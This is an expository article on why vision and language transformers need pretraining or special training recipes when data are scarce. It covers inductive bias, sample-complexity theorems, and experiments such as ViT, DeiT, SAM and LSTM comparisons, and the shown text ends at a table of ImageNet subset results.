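# Why Transformers Need Pretraining When Data Are Scarce: Inductive Bias, Masked Reconstruction and Data Efficiency

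## What attention, convolution and recurrence assume about data

A transformer is a kind of neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are learned from examples. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and it has since become the usual design for language, images and speech. Transformers usually do worse than older designs when the training set is small. A common remedy is to train them first on a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting a hidden part of each input from the rest.

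The usual explanation for why transformers do poorly when data are scarce starts with the fact that they assume much less about their data than convolutional and recurrent networks do. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, assume that neighbouring pixels are related. Recurrent networks, long the standard for text, assume that a sequence unfolds in order.

### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples doesn't determine what a learner should predict for a new input. Suppose the examples map 1 to 2, 2 to 4, and 3 to 6. For the input 4, a learner that fits straight lines predicts 8, while one that copies the answer of the nearest example predicts 6. Both have zero error on the three examples, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either. A learner that allows cubic curves could predict any number. For example, 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits all three examples and gives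 14.

These learners differ in their inductive bias, the assumptions in an architecture or training method that favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the idea its standard form in 1980. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), he defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, and argued that a learner without bias can do no better than memorise. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) defines bias in logical terms, as the smallest set of assumptions from which one can deduce the learner's prediction, given the training data and a new input. The line-fitter above assumes that the function is linear, and the copier assumes that inputs close together have the same answer.

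A neural network's assumptions are harder to identify, but experiments can expose them. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained small networks on a single example, such as an input of 30 copies of one symbol paired with an output of 30 copies of another. They then tested inputs of other lengths. A network could have learned to match the length of the input or to write 30 symbols whatever the input. LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, matched the length in at least 96% of 100 training runs. Transformers wrote the memorised string in more than 97% of runs, and convolutional networks did so in more than 90%. The LSTMs needed a long enough example, and never learned to count from a string of ten. These networks had only one layer each, so the result doesn't show how a large modern model counts, but it does show that different designs can learn different rules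 from the same example.

A model that makes stronger assumptions about its data is less flexible but needs fewer examples. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error is called its sample complexity. For example, two noiseless points determine a straight line, whereas a polynomial of degree 15 has 16 coefficients and needs 16 points. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick et al., 2018) describes this trade-off and the risk that performance suffers when an assumption does not match the data.

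Convolution is the standard example of a hard inductive bias, but an assumption can also be a preference that the data can override. Wilson (2025) calls this a soft inductive bias in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. The paper's example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. The polynomial fits a line when the data lie on one, and can curve when they don't. On three test problems, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every training-set size.

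### Convolution

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of its input. In the common 3 by 3 case, it takes a pixel and its eight neighbours, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b), where a and b each run over −1, 0 and 1.

The nine weights w form a filter, and the layer slides the same filter over every position. (Real layers keep a separate set of nine for each pair of input and output channels.)

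In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. A single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so a fully connected layer with an output of the same size needs about 2.5 billion weights, while the convolutional filter needs nine. Wilson describes a convolutional network as a fully connected one in which the designer has removed most of the weights and reused the rest at every position.

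Removing the distant weights builds in locality, the assumption that nearby parts of an input matter most to each other. Using the same remaining weights at every position is called weight sharing. It makes the layer translation-equivariant, so if a cat moves two pixels to the right, the layer's response to the cat does too. In symbols, f(Tx) = T f(x), where f is the layer and T is the shift. The *Convolutional Neural Networks* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning also derives the converse: a linear layer that is both local and translation-equivariant must be a convolution.

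These assumptions suit photographs. Battaglia and colleagues point out that nearby pixels vary together, that this link weakens with distance, and that the statistics of one part of a picture resemble those of another. The textbook illustrates what a network without these assumptions is missing by applying the same random shuffle of pixel positions to every image in a dataset and retraining. A fully connected network reaches the same accuracy as before, even though the pictures now look like static to a person, because it never used the layout. For a convolutional network, the shuffle destroys the neighbourhoods its filters depend on.

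### Recurrence

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward, the hidden state h:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

At step t, the function f combines the previous summary with the current item x_t. The weights in f are the same at every step, so a recurrent network shares weights over time as a convolution shares them over space, and it processes a pattern the same way whether it comes early or late.

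The formula also builds in order, because f must finish with one item before it can take the next, and it favours recent items. In a sentence of 100 words, the last word enters the final state directly, while the first passes through 99 further applications of f, any of which may weaken or overwrite it. Vaswani and colleagues compared designs by the length of the path between two positions, since longer paths make dependencies harder to learn. The longest path through a recurrent layer grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Ordinary convolutions need a deep stack of layers to connect the two ends of a long sequence, whereas self-attention connects any two positions in one step.

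### Self-attention

A transformer receives its input as a list of tokens, each a vector of numbers that stands for a piece of a word or a piece of an image. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the list and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query vector; without that division large scores would leave almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The new token is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

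softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Attention also shares weights, since it applies the same three matrices to every token, but it doesn't fix in advance which tokens influence which. A convolution uses the same filter for every input, whereas attention computes its filter from the input. *Transformers in Vision* (2021) treats this as the main difference between the two. Mijangos and colleagues express attention's assumption as a graph in which every token connects to every other.

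Nothing in the formula refers to where a token stands. Let P be the matrix that shuffles the tokens into some other order. Shuffling the input replaces Q, K and V by PQ, PK and PV, and the layer then computes

softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ / √d) PV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The first step holds because softmax treats each row separately and does not depend on the order of the entries. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. So the layer produces the same outputs in the new order, a property called permutation equivariance. For example, the word "dog" would get the same vector in "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

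Text generators are a partial exception. They predict the next word, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Mijangos and colleagues prove that this restriction amounts to assuming an order. Engineers call the restriction masked attention, which is unrelated to masking inputs for pretraining.

### A photograph as 196 tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), a nearly unmodified transformer applied to images. It cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens. Each attention head, one of several copies of the attention operation that run side by side, computes a weight for every pair of patches, or 196 × 196 = 38,416 weights. (An extra token used for classification raises the count to 38,809.) The base model has 12 layers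 of 12 heads, so it computes about 5.5 million weights between patches for each photograph, and these weights change from one photograph to the next. A 3 by 3 filter, by contrast, has nine fixed positions, whose weights are the same for every photograph. Using patches greatly reduces the number of attention weights. With one token per pixel, each head would need 2.5 billion, as many as the fully connected layer above.

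Attention ignores order, so a transformer needs another source of position information. Vaswani and colleagues add to each token a vector of sine and cosine values that encodes its place in the sequence. ViT learns one position embedding per patch. According to *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020), such absolute embeddings break permutation equivariance without providing translation equivariance. When an object moves to other patches, it is combined with different position vectors, so the network need not process it the same way. Encodings that depend only on the distance between two tokens do provide translation equivariance, and *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) includes the newer rotary embeddings in this group. In images, this equivariance holds only for shifts by whole patches, because a shift of three pixels changes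 the contents of every patch.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested the model without position embeddings on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using five labelled images per class. Accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% with ordinary position embeddings and 64.0% with either two-dimensional or relative ones. A network that treats a photograph as an unordered set of patches can evidently still classify many photographs correctly, at least when each patch is intact.

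ViT uses the structure of images in a few places. Cutting the image into squares keeps neighbouring pixels together in one token. Between attention layers, a small fully connected network processes each token separately with the same weights, so this part of the model is local and translation-equivariant. Running a trained model on larger images involves interpolating its position embeddings according to their two-dimensional layout. Otherwise, the position embeddings start out with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from data.

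A vision transformer can learn spatial structure during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together had similar position embeddings, and the pattern of similarities reflected the image's rows and columns. Some heads in the early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as a convolution does. Wilson cites evidence that a trained vision transformer can be more translation-equivariant than a convolutional network, whose equivariance is imperfect in practice because of sampling artefacts.

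Transformers can also represent convolutions. In *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that one attention layer with nine heads and relative position encodings can reproduce any ordinary convolution on an image cut into patches, and that eight heads are not enough. Their construction ignores the content-based attention scores and has each head attend to a different patch in the surrounding 3 by 3 block, then applies the filter in a final linear step. The proof does not cover the original ViT, which uses only absolute position embeddings. Still, Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that poor results on small datasets come mainly from how the transformer generalises. The transformer can represent a good solution, but a small training set leaves many others that fit equally well.

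Transformers assume little about position, but they still have inductive biases. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed nonlinear functions inside a transformer with curves fitted to one task, froze the curves, and retrained the network from random weights. On four-digit addition, the altered network learned two to three times faster. Most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many altered networks did worse than the standard one. On English text, the gains were small. The standard transformer's biases therefore suit natural language better than computer code, and suit arithmetic badly.

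### Training, testing and two kinds of scarcity

A network trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from the task's labelled examples. Pretraining adds an earlier stage, on other data or with another objective, so that training on the labelled task starts from weights that already encode something useful. This stage may use labels, as when Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViT to classify 303 million photographs, or it may use none, as in masked reconstruction, where the network predicts hidden parts of the input.

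Fine-tuning continues training all the pretrained weights on the labelled task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first replaced the old output layer with a new one that had one output for each class in the new task. A linear probe freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a linear classifier on the features they produce. It can miss information that fine-tuning can use but a linear classifier cannot, so a network with a low probe score may still do well after fine-tuning. The five-image test of position embeddings above was a linear probe.

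"Little data" can mean few labels or few images. The VTAB benchmark, on which Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested ViT, has 19 tasks, some using medical or satellite images, with 1,000 labelled training examples each. Labels were scarce, but the model had already trained on hundreds of millions of images. Similarly, a hospital with 50,000 scans, of which a radiologist has labelled 500, can pretrain on all 50,000 because masked reconstruction needs no labels. A hospital with only 500 scans in total is short of both images and labels. It must either use a network pretrained on something else, perhaps ordinary photographs, or pretrain on the same 500 scans that it will later use for the labelled task, which is called self-pretraining.

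## The view that transformers need more data because they lack built-in assumptions

The usual explanation is that a vision transformer must learn from its training images the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network's design. If there are too few images to learn this structure, the transformer learns patterns that fit the training set but not new images.

The explanation also implies that the convolutional network's advantage should shrink as the training set grows. Its assumptions may eventually even hurt its performance, because photographs don't obey them exactly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put forward this view when they introduced ViT, and they ran two experiments that bear on it.

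### The ViT data-size experiments

Both experiments compared ViTs with ResNets, a widely used family of deep convolutional networks. In one, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs to classify three collections of labelled photographs: ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), ImageNet-21k (14 million in 21,000 classes) and Google's in-house JFT (303 million in 18,000 classes). They then fine-tuned every model on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test photographs that each model classified correctly.

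| Model | Weights | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on JFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, 32-pixel patches | 86M | 73.38 | 81.28 | 80.73 |
| ViT-Large, 32-pixel patches | 307M | 71.16 | 80.99 | 84.37 |
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | 86M | 77.91 | 83.97 | 84.15 |
| ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | 307M | 76.53 | 85.15 | 87.12 |
| ViT-Huge, 14-pixel patches | 632M | not tested | 85.13 | 88.04 |

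After pretraining on ImageNet alone, the ResNets beat the ViTs, and the Large ViTs did worse than the Base ones. With 14 million images, the two sizes performed about equally. With the 303 million images in JFT, Large was three to four points ahead, while Base gained almost nothing from the extra 289 million images. A bigger network can fit more wrong patterns when examples are few, but it can also make use of more examples. The ViTs also overtook the ResNets on JFT. With some further tuning, the 16-pixel ViT-Large reached 87.76% accuracy, against 87.54% for a very large ResNet pretrained on the same images, and took about a fifteenth of the computing time.

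However, the three collections differ in their classes as well as their size, and the training settings changed with them. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, was 0.3 on ImageNet, 0.03 on ImageNet-21k and 0.1 on JFT. ViT-Large with 16-pixel patches was trained for 14 passes through JFT, or about 4.2 billion image presentations, compared with 300 passes through ImageNet, or about 390 million.

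The other experiment removed most of these differences. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images, and on the full set, using the same settings each time and no extra regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage overfitting). They kept the best version of each model from training and scored it with a linear probe that used a few labelled ImageNet photographs per class. A ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches did much worse than a ResNet of similar computational cost on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. The same was true of a larger pair, ViT-Large and a 152-layer ResNet. The ResNets' accuracy levelled off sooner as the training set grew.

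Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". They meant that convolution's assumptions help on smaller datasets, but on larger ones a network does as well or better by learning the relevant patterns from the images. Their results with hybrid models, which feed the output of a ResNet into a transformer, fit this reading. The convolutional layers helped when pretraining used a modest amount of computation. One hybrid reached 84.90% on ImageNet after 106 exaFLOPs of pretraining (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), whereas a plain ViT needed 224 to reach 84.15%. The benefit disappeared for the largest models, where a hybrid and a plain ViT both scored 87.12% after nearly equal amounts of computation.

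The crossover is convincing for these models and settings, but it is less clear that inductive bias explains it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out extra regularisation in the subset experiment to measure the intrinsic properties of each model. This choice affects the two models unequally, because regularisation matters most when data are scarce and a flexible model needs it more than a constrained one. A weight penalty is also a soft inductive bias in Wilson's sense, so the experiment withheld one kind of assumption from both networks while the ResNet kept another kind in its architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found that strong regularisation was key when training on ImageNet from scratch, and later researchers got much better ImageNet results from ViTs with stronger training recipes.

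ResNets and ViTs also differ in many ways besides locality and weight sharing. For example, a ResNet shrinks the image in stages, while a ViT keeps the same grid of patches throughout. The smallest dataset in either experiment had 1.3 million images, so these results don't directly show what happens with the few thousand that a hospital might have.

### What locality and weight sharing save

Theorists can isolate the effect of an assumption by comparing networks that differ only in that assumption. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compares three networks with one hidden layer: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a locally connected one. In the locally connected network, each hidden unit receives one patch, as in the convolutional network, but every patch has its own weights. Comparing it with the fully connected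 network therefore isolates the effect of locality, and comparing it with the convolutional network isolates the effect of weight sharing.

Their task is a simplified version of finding an object that can appear anywhere in a picture. An image consists of k patches of d pixels each. There is a fixed pattern w*, a vector of d numbers and length 1, which the learner doesn't know. To make an example, one picks a label y, either +1 or −1, and a patch i, both at random. The pixels are then

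x⁽ⁱ⁾ = y · w* + noise, and x⁽ʲ⁾ = noise for every other patch j,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The network must predict y. The difficulty is that only one patch carries any information, and it changes from image to image.

Lahoti and colleagues proved how the number of examples needed to reach a fixed small error grows with the number of patches, k, and the number of values in each patch, d. The ViT divides an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so for a single colour channel k = 196 and d = 256. The formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and the table sets σ² to 1, so the figures show relative scale, not how many examples are needed.

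| Network | Weights | Enough examples | Examples it cannot do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | d = 256 | k + d = 452 | not stated |
| Locally connected | kd = 50,176 | k(k + d) = 88,592 | kd = 50,176 |
| Fully connected | k²d = 9,834,496 | not stated | k²d = 9,834,496 |

Weight sharing therefore reduces the data requirement by a factor of at least 50,176 / 452, or about 111. Locality reduces it by at least 9,834,496 / 88,592, which is also about 111. The gaps widen as images grow: doubling the number of patches raises the figure for the convolutional network by 43%, doubles the minimum for the locally connected network, and quadruples the minimum for the fully connected one.

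The pattern can appear in k places, and a fully connected network has to learn each place almost separately, with only one k-th of the examples for each. For each place, it must estimate a vector with kd coordinates, because its architecture doesn't specify which pixels belong to the patch. Estimating such a vector through the noise takes about σ²kd examples, so the total m must satisfy m/k ≥ σ²kd, which gives the lower bound m ≥ σ²k²d. A locally connected network also learns each place separately, but each vector has only d coordinates, so m ≥ σ²kd. A convolutional network uses every example to learn the same filter. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the extra k in the convolutional network's bound comes from how gradient descent works or from how they analysed it.

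The lower bounds apply only to certain training methods. Without that restriction, an algorithm could set most of a fully connected network's weights to zero and copy the rest from place to place, turning the network into a convolutional one. The proof covers methods such as gradient descent from random weights, which perform equally well after a rotation of all the data that replaces the pixels with mixtures of one another. Shuffling the pixels, which made no difference to the fully connected network in the textbook's experiment, is one such rotation, so these methods can't benefit from the pixels' original layout.

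An earlier result concerned computation rather than the number of examples. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) considered inputs of n bits whose label depends only on k consecutive bits. They proved that gradient descent on a convolutional network of polynomial size learns such a rule when k is about log n, but can fail on a fully connected network unless the network is larger than any polynomial in n. Their hard case is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of −1s among the k bits is odd or even. A fully connected network starts from random weights that treat all positions alike, so k adjacent bits are as hard to find as any other k bits. With 1,000 bits and k = 10, there are 991 windows of adjacent bits but about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. The network's initial gradient is then so close to zero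 that training stalls, even with unlimited examples.

In this problem weight sharing makes no difference, and locally connected networks do as well as convolutional ones. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz took this as a hint that locality is the main source of convolution's advantage. Lahoti and colleagues found that sharing matters as much as locality. The two results are compatible, because the important window stays in one place in the earlier task but moves in the later one. Sharing helps only if the same pattern appears in different positions, as a cat does in photographs. The earlier theorem also guarantees less in practice than it may seem to, because its convolutional network needs on the order of n³ log² n units, and for 1,000 bits n³ alone is a billion.

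Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, bounded the gap between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. For a convolutional network with average pooling, the main term of their bound is

2 · √(O/|G|) · b · M₁ · M₂ / √m.

Here m is the number of training examples, b limits the size of the inputs, M₁ and M₂ limit the size of the weights, |G| is the number of positions, and O is the largest number of filter windows that contain any one pixel. If the filter is as large as the image, O equals |G| and the square root is 1. With a 3 by 3 filter on a 224 by 224 pixel image, O is 9 and |G| is 50,176, so this term is about 75 times smaller for weights of the same size.

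Behboodi and Cesa also found that some non-equivariant ways of sharing weights give the same bound as convolution. Equivariance has a separate benefit when the task has the symmetry. These bounds are upper limits on the gap, so they can't prove that a network without locality must do worse. A smaller gap also doesn't always mean a better network. In Behboodi and Cesa's experiments on small images, restricting filters to low frequencies shrank the gap but often lowered test accuracy, because the networks fitted the data less well.

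### Do the theorems apply to transformers?

None of these theorems covers attention, and a ViT is not a fully connected network. It shares much with the convolutional network in Lahoti and colleagues' proof, which multiplies each patch by one shared filter, discards weak responses and adds up the rest. A ViT also multiplies each patch by one shared matrix, the small network that processes each token separately can discard weak responses, and averaging the tokens at the end adds up the rest. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging works about as well as the extra classification token, given a suitable learning rate.) So if the pattern always lines up with the patch grid, as it does in the theorem, a ViT can represent the same solution without using its position embeddings or attention layers. The theorem doesn't address whether gradient descent would find that solution from a few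 hundred examples.

A ViT also lacks the assumption that neighbouring patches are related. The convolutional network in the proof lacks it too, since shuffling the patches would not change its output. The task can't show how much lacking it hurts, because a single patch determines the label. Lahoti and colleagues leave images with signals in several patches, and the role of depth in linking them, to future work.

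The theorems support the general principle that an assumption that matches the data can cut the number of examples needed by a large factor. They don't show that ViTs trail ResNets for this reason or predict the size of the gap, so the argument about ViTs depends on experiments.

### Recurrent networks and transformers on small text collections

If the view is right, recurrent networks should have a similar advantage on text, because they also build in more assumptions than transformers. In *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) trained several models from scratch on four nested samples of American newswire, with 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens. The models included an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, a transformer with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), and a 5-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts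 of short word sequences. The table shows perplexity on the same held-out text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Training tokens | LSTM | Transformer (GPT-2 design) | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98 | 530 | 240 |
| 5 million | 66 | 183 | 159 |
| 14 million | 59 | 37 | 126 |
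| 42 million | 57 | 32 | 106 |

The transformer did worse than the LSTM, and even worse than simply counting word sequences, on the two smaller samples, but far better than both on the larger ones. This closely resembles the crossover in images.

But the comparison has some of the same problems. The transformer had 124 million weights at every size, while the LSTM had 13 million on the smallest sample and 88 million on the largest. Hu and colleagues warn that the transformer's poor results on little text may come from having too many weights rather than from a basic problem with the architecture. Its vocabulary of word pieces came from the original GPT-2, which was trained on a much larger collection, so the transformer was not strictly learning from newswire alone. Hu and colleagues also did little tuning beyond the settings published for each model.

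Later comparisons at matched sizes found much smaller differences. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *BabyHGRN*, trained networks of 300 to 360 million weights on 10 million words and averaged their scores on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge. A classic LSTM scored 54.8 and a transformer 56.0, so recurrence alone didn't beat attention. HGRN2, a newer recurrent design, scored 57.5.

In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), the same team changed less between the two models, replacing a transformer's attention layers with a modern recurrent layer and keeping nearly everything else. After training on 10 million words, the recurrent version averaged 35.96 on six tests, against 32.27 for the transformer. After 100 million words, the scores were 35.42 and 35.03. The shrinking lead fits the view, but all of the advantage at 10 million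 words came from one test of keeping track of objects as they change, on which the recurrent model scored 40.93 and the transformer 18.07. Results on that test were also erratic, with the recurrent design scoring between 15 and 41 across the training sets the team tried.

*The Importance of Context in Very Low Resource Language Modeling* (2022) reports that with still less text, fewer than 100,000 sentences, simpler n-gram models did better than neural ones. Limiting the neural model's self-attention was the most effective of three remedies and improved results on later tasks by up to 5% in English, Hindi and Turkish. This is more direct evidence for the view than a comparison of different architectures, because it comes from adding a restriction to one transformer and measuring the benefit.

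Training recipes also complicate this evidence. In *Low-Resource Language Modelling of South African Languages* (2021), a heavily regularised LSTM beat a transformer on all three small datasets. The paper mentions a report that a modified transformer can match that LSTM when it uses the same regularisation, but adds that other researchers had struggled to reproduce the result.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured sample complexity directly in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They trained transformers and recurrent networks to add a list of numbers modulo m, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by m. In more than 200,000 training runs, they searched for the smallest training set from which each model learned the task. When the models received only the final answer as a target, the transformers failed on all but the easiest settings. Single-layer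 recurrent networks learned the task for longer lists and larger m, from training sets that were orders of magnitude smaller.

The ranking depended on how the training examples presented the intermediate steps. For example, with m = 5, the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has running totals 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The recurrent networks did best when they had to give each total right after reading the corresponding number, which matches how they process a list. The transformers did best when they read the whole list first and then wrote out the totals one after another, because they could look back at what they had already written. For m = 5 and lists of up to 20 numbers, a transformer needed about 1,700 examples in this format and about 2 million in the other. The recurrent networks struggled with the format that suited transformers because they had to hold the whole list in memory before writing anything.

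Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at whether learning to add lists of one length helped with lists of another length. It helped the recurrent networks, but the transformers learned a mostly separate solution for each length, much as the fully connected network in Lahoti and colleagues' proof has to learn the same pattern again in every position.

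## The view that transformers can learn from small datasets without pretraining

Some researchers accept that plain vision transformers do badly on small datasets but deny that they need pretraining. One group blames the training recipe: the optimiser, the regularisation and the random changes made to each image. They argue that an unchanged transformer can catch up with a convolutional network if the recipe suits it. Another group adds the assumptions about images that plain transformers lack, either by building locality into the attention layers or by using a convolutional network as a teacher. Both groups have closed most of the gap on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. On a few thousand images, plain transformers usually remain far behind without help from convolution.

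### The DeiT recipe

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the architecture of ViT-Base, which had scored 77.91% after training on ImageNet alone, and changed how it was trained. Their version, DeiT (data-efficient image transformer), reached 81.8% on images of 224 by 224 pixels. After further training at 384 by 384, the resolution of the earlier result, it reached 83.1%. The main training run took 53 hours on one machine and used no images from outside ImageNet.

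Much of the new recipe is data augmentation, which alters each training image at random. Mixup blends two photographs pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and weights the two labels by area. Random erasing blanks out a rectangle. The recipe also includes stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, and a weight decay of 0.05 instead of 0.3.

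Touvron and colleagues removed parts of the training recipe to see which ones mattered. Accuracy at 224 pixels fell from 81.8% to 75.8% without mixup and CutMix, and to 76.5% without repeated augmentation, which trains on several altered copies of each image. Removing either random erasing or stochastic depth lowered it to below 5%, possibly because the other settings no longer suited the network. Such a sensitive recipe takes a lot of searching to find, and settings found on ImageNet may not work well for a small set of medical scans.

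Touvron and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, RegNetY-16GF, with a similar recipe. With 84 million weights, it reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 224 pixels, 1.1 points above DeiT. Among smaller networks, a convolutional network with 21 million weights reached 80.0% and a transformer with 22 million reached 79.8%. So the recipe cut the transformers' gap to convolutional networks on ImageNet to about a point or less.

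### The distillation token

Touvron and colleagues gained more from distillation, in which one network, the student, learns from the predictions of another, the teacher. A teacher's prediction can be more useful than the original label. For example, if a photograph labelled "cat" shows a wide landscape with a small cat in one corner, a random crop may leave the cat out. The label is then wrong for that crop, but the teacher's prediction for the same crop can reflect what is in it.

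Alongside the class token that a ViT already uses for classification, Touvron and colleagues added a distillation token, which passes through the same layers and exchanges information with the other tokens through attention. It has its own classifier and its own target. The class token has to predict the true label y, and the distillation token has to predict y_t, the class that the teacher considers most likely:

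loss = ½ · CE(p_class, y) + ½ · CE(p_distil, y_t)

Here p_class and p_distil are the probabilities from the two classifiers, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the target class a low probability. To classify a new image, the network adds the two sets of probabilities.

With a RegNetY-16GF teacher, accuracy at 224 pixels rose from 81.8% to 83.4%. Copying the teacher's full set of probabilities, the traditional method, gave no gain. Training for 1,000 passes through ImageNet and then training further at 384 pixels raised accuracy to 85.2%, compared with 84.15% for the same-sized ViT pretrained on JFT. To check that the gain didn't come from just having an extra token, Touvron and colleagues trained a network with two class tokens and gave both the same target. The two tokens became nearly identical, and accuracy did not improve.

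The type of teacher mattered more than its accuracy. A DeiT teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a small RegNetY with only 80.0% produced one with 82.7%. Touvron and colleagues think the convolutional teacher probably passes on its inductive bias. In support, they found that an ordinary DeiT and the RegNetY-16GF classified 13.3% of test images differently, and that distillation reduced this to 10.2%. This evidence is only suggestive, because any student should come to agree more with its teacher. But if they are right, the 85.2% reached with a teacher is not evidence that a transformer can do without convolution's assumptions. The 83.1% reached without a teacher is better evidence for that.

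### How much data a recipe is worth

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) compared the benefit of augmentation and regularisation with that of more training data. They used the same code to train ViTs of several sizes under 28 combinations of augmentation, dropout, stochastic depth and weight decay. Their best models trained on ImageNet did about as well as the same models trained without augmentation or regularisation on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger. With augmentation, regularisation and longer training, models trained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat Dosovitskiy and colleagues' models trained on JFT.

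Steiner and colleagues found that training on more heavily altered images could match the accuracy of training on more images, but took roughly as much computation. When they fixed computation at only 30 passes through ImageNet-21k, augmentation and regularisation hurt all but the largest models. With 300 passes, they helped more of the models.

The tenfold figure also applies to accuracy on ImageNet itself. When Steiner and colleagues moved models to the 19 tasks of VTAB, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did significantly better than those pretrained on ImageNet with the same amount of computation. The difference was much less clear on ImageNet's validation images. Augmentation can improve a network on its training task without teaching it as much about other kinds of images as more data would. Steiner and colleagues add that augmentation cannot substitute for more data when the dataset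 is arbitrarily small.

### Sharpness-aware training

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, traced the problem to sharp minima. Training moves a network's weights towards a minimum of the loss. If the loss rises steeply around that minimum, a small change in the weights ruins the fit, and the network often does poorly on new data. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss function's matrix of second derivatives, which is its greatest curvature in any direction. It was 738.8 for a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches and 179.8 for a 152-layer ResNet.

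They then used an existing method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over w the maximum of L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Here w is the vector of weights, L is the training loss and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so at each step SAM moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update therefore needs two gradient computations, which about doubles the computation.

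SAM lowered the ViT's curvature to 20.9 and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 74.6% to 79.9%, with only basic cropping and flipping for augmentation. The ResNet gained 0.8 points, from 78.5% to 79.3%. A ViT that receives its input from a ResNet gained 2.7 points, and MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with fully connected layers across patches, gained 11.0. Architectures with fewer built-in assumptions about images gained more, which suggests that a preference for flat solutions can partly substitute for locality and weight sharing.

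Chen and colleagues repeated the training on random fractions of ImageNet, using four recipes for each network: the plain one, SAM, strong augmentation, and SAM with strong augmentation. The table gives the accuracy of the plain recipe and of the best of the four.

| Training images | ResNet-152, plain | ViT-Base, plain | ResNet-152, best | ViT-Base, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 78.5 | 74.6 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
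| 641,000 | 74.2 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| 320,000 | 68.0 | 52.4 | 70.6 | 66.8 |
| 128,000 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 59.5 | 46.1 |

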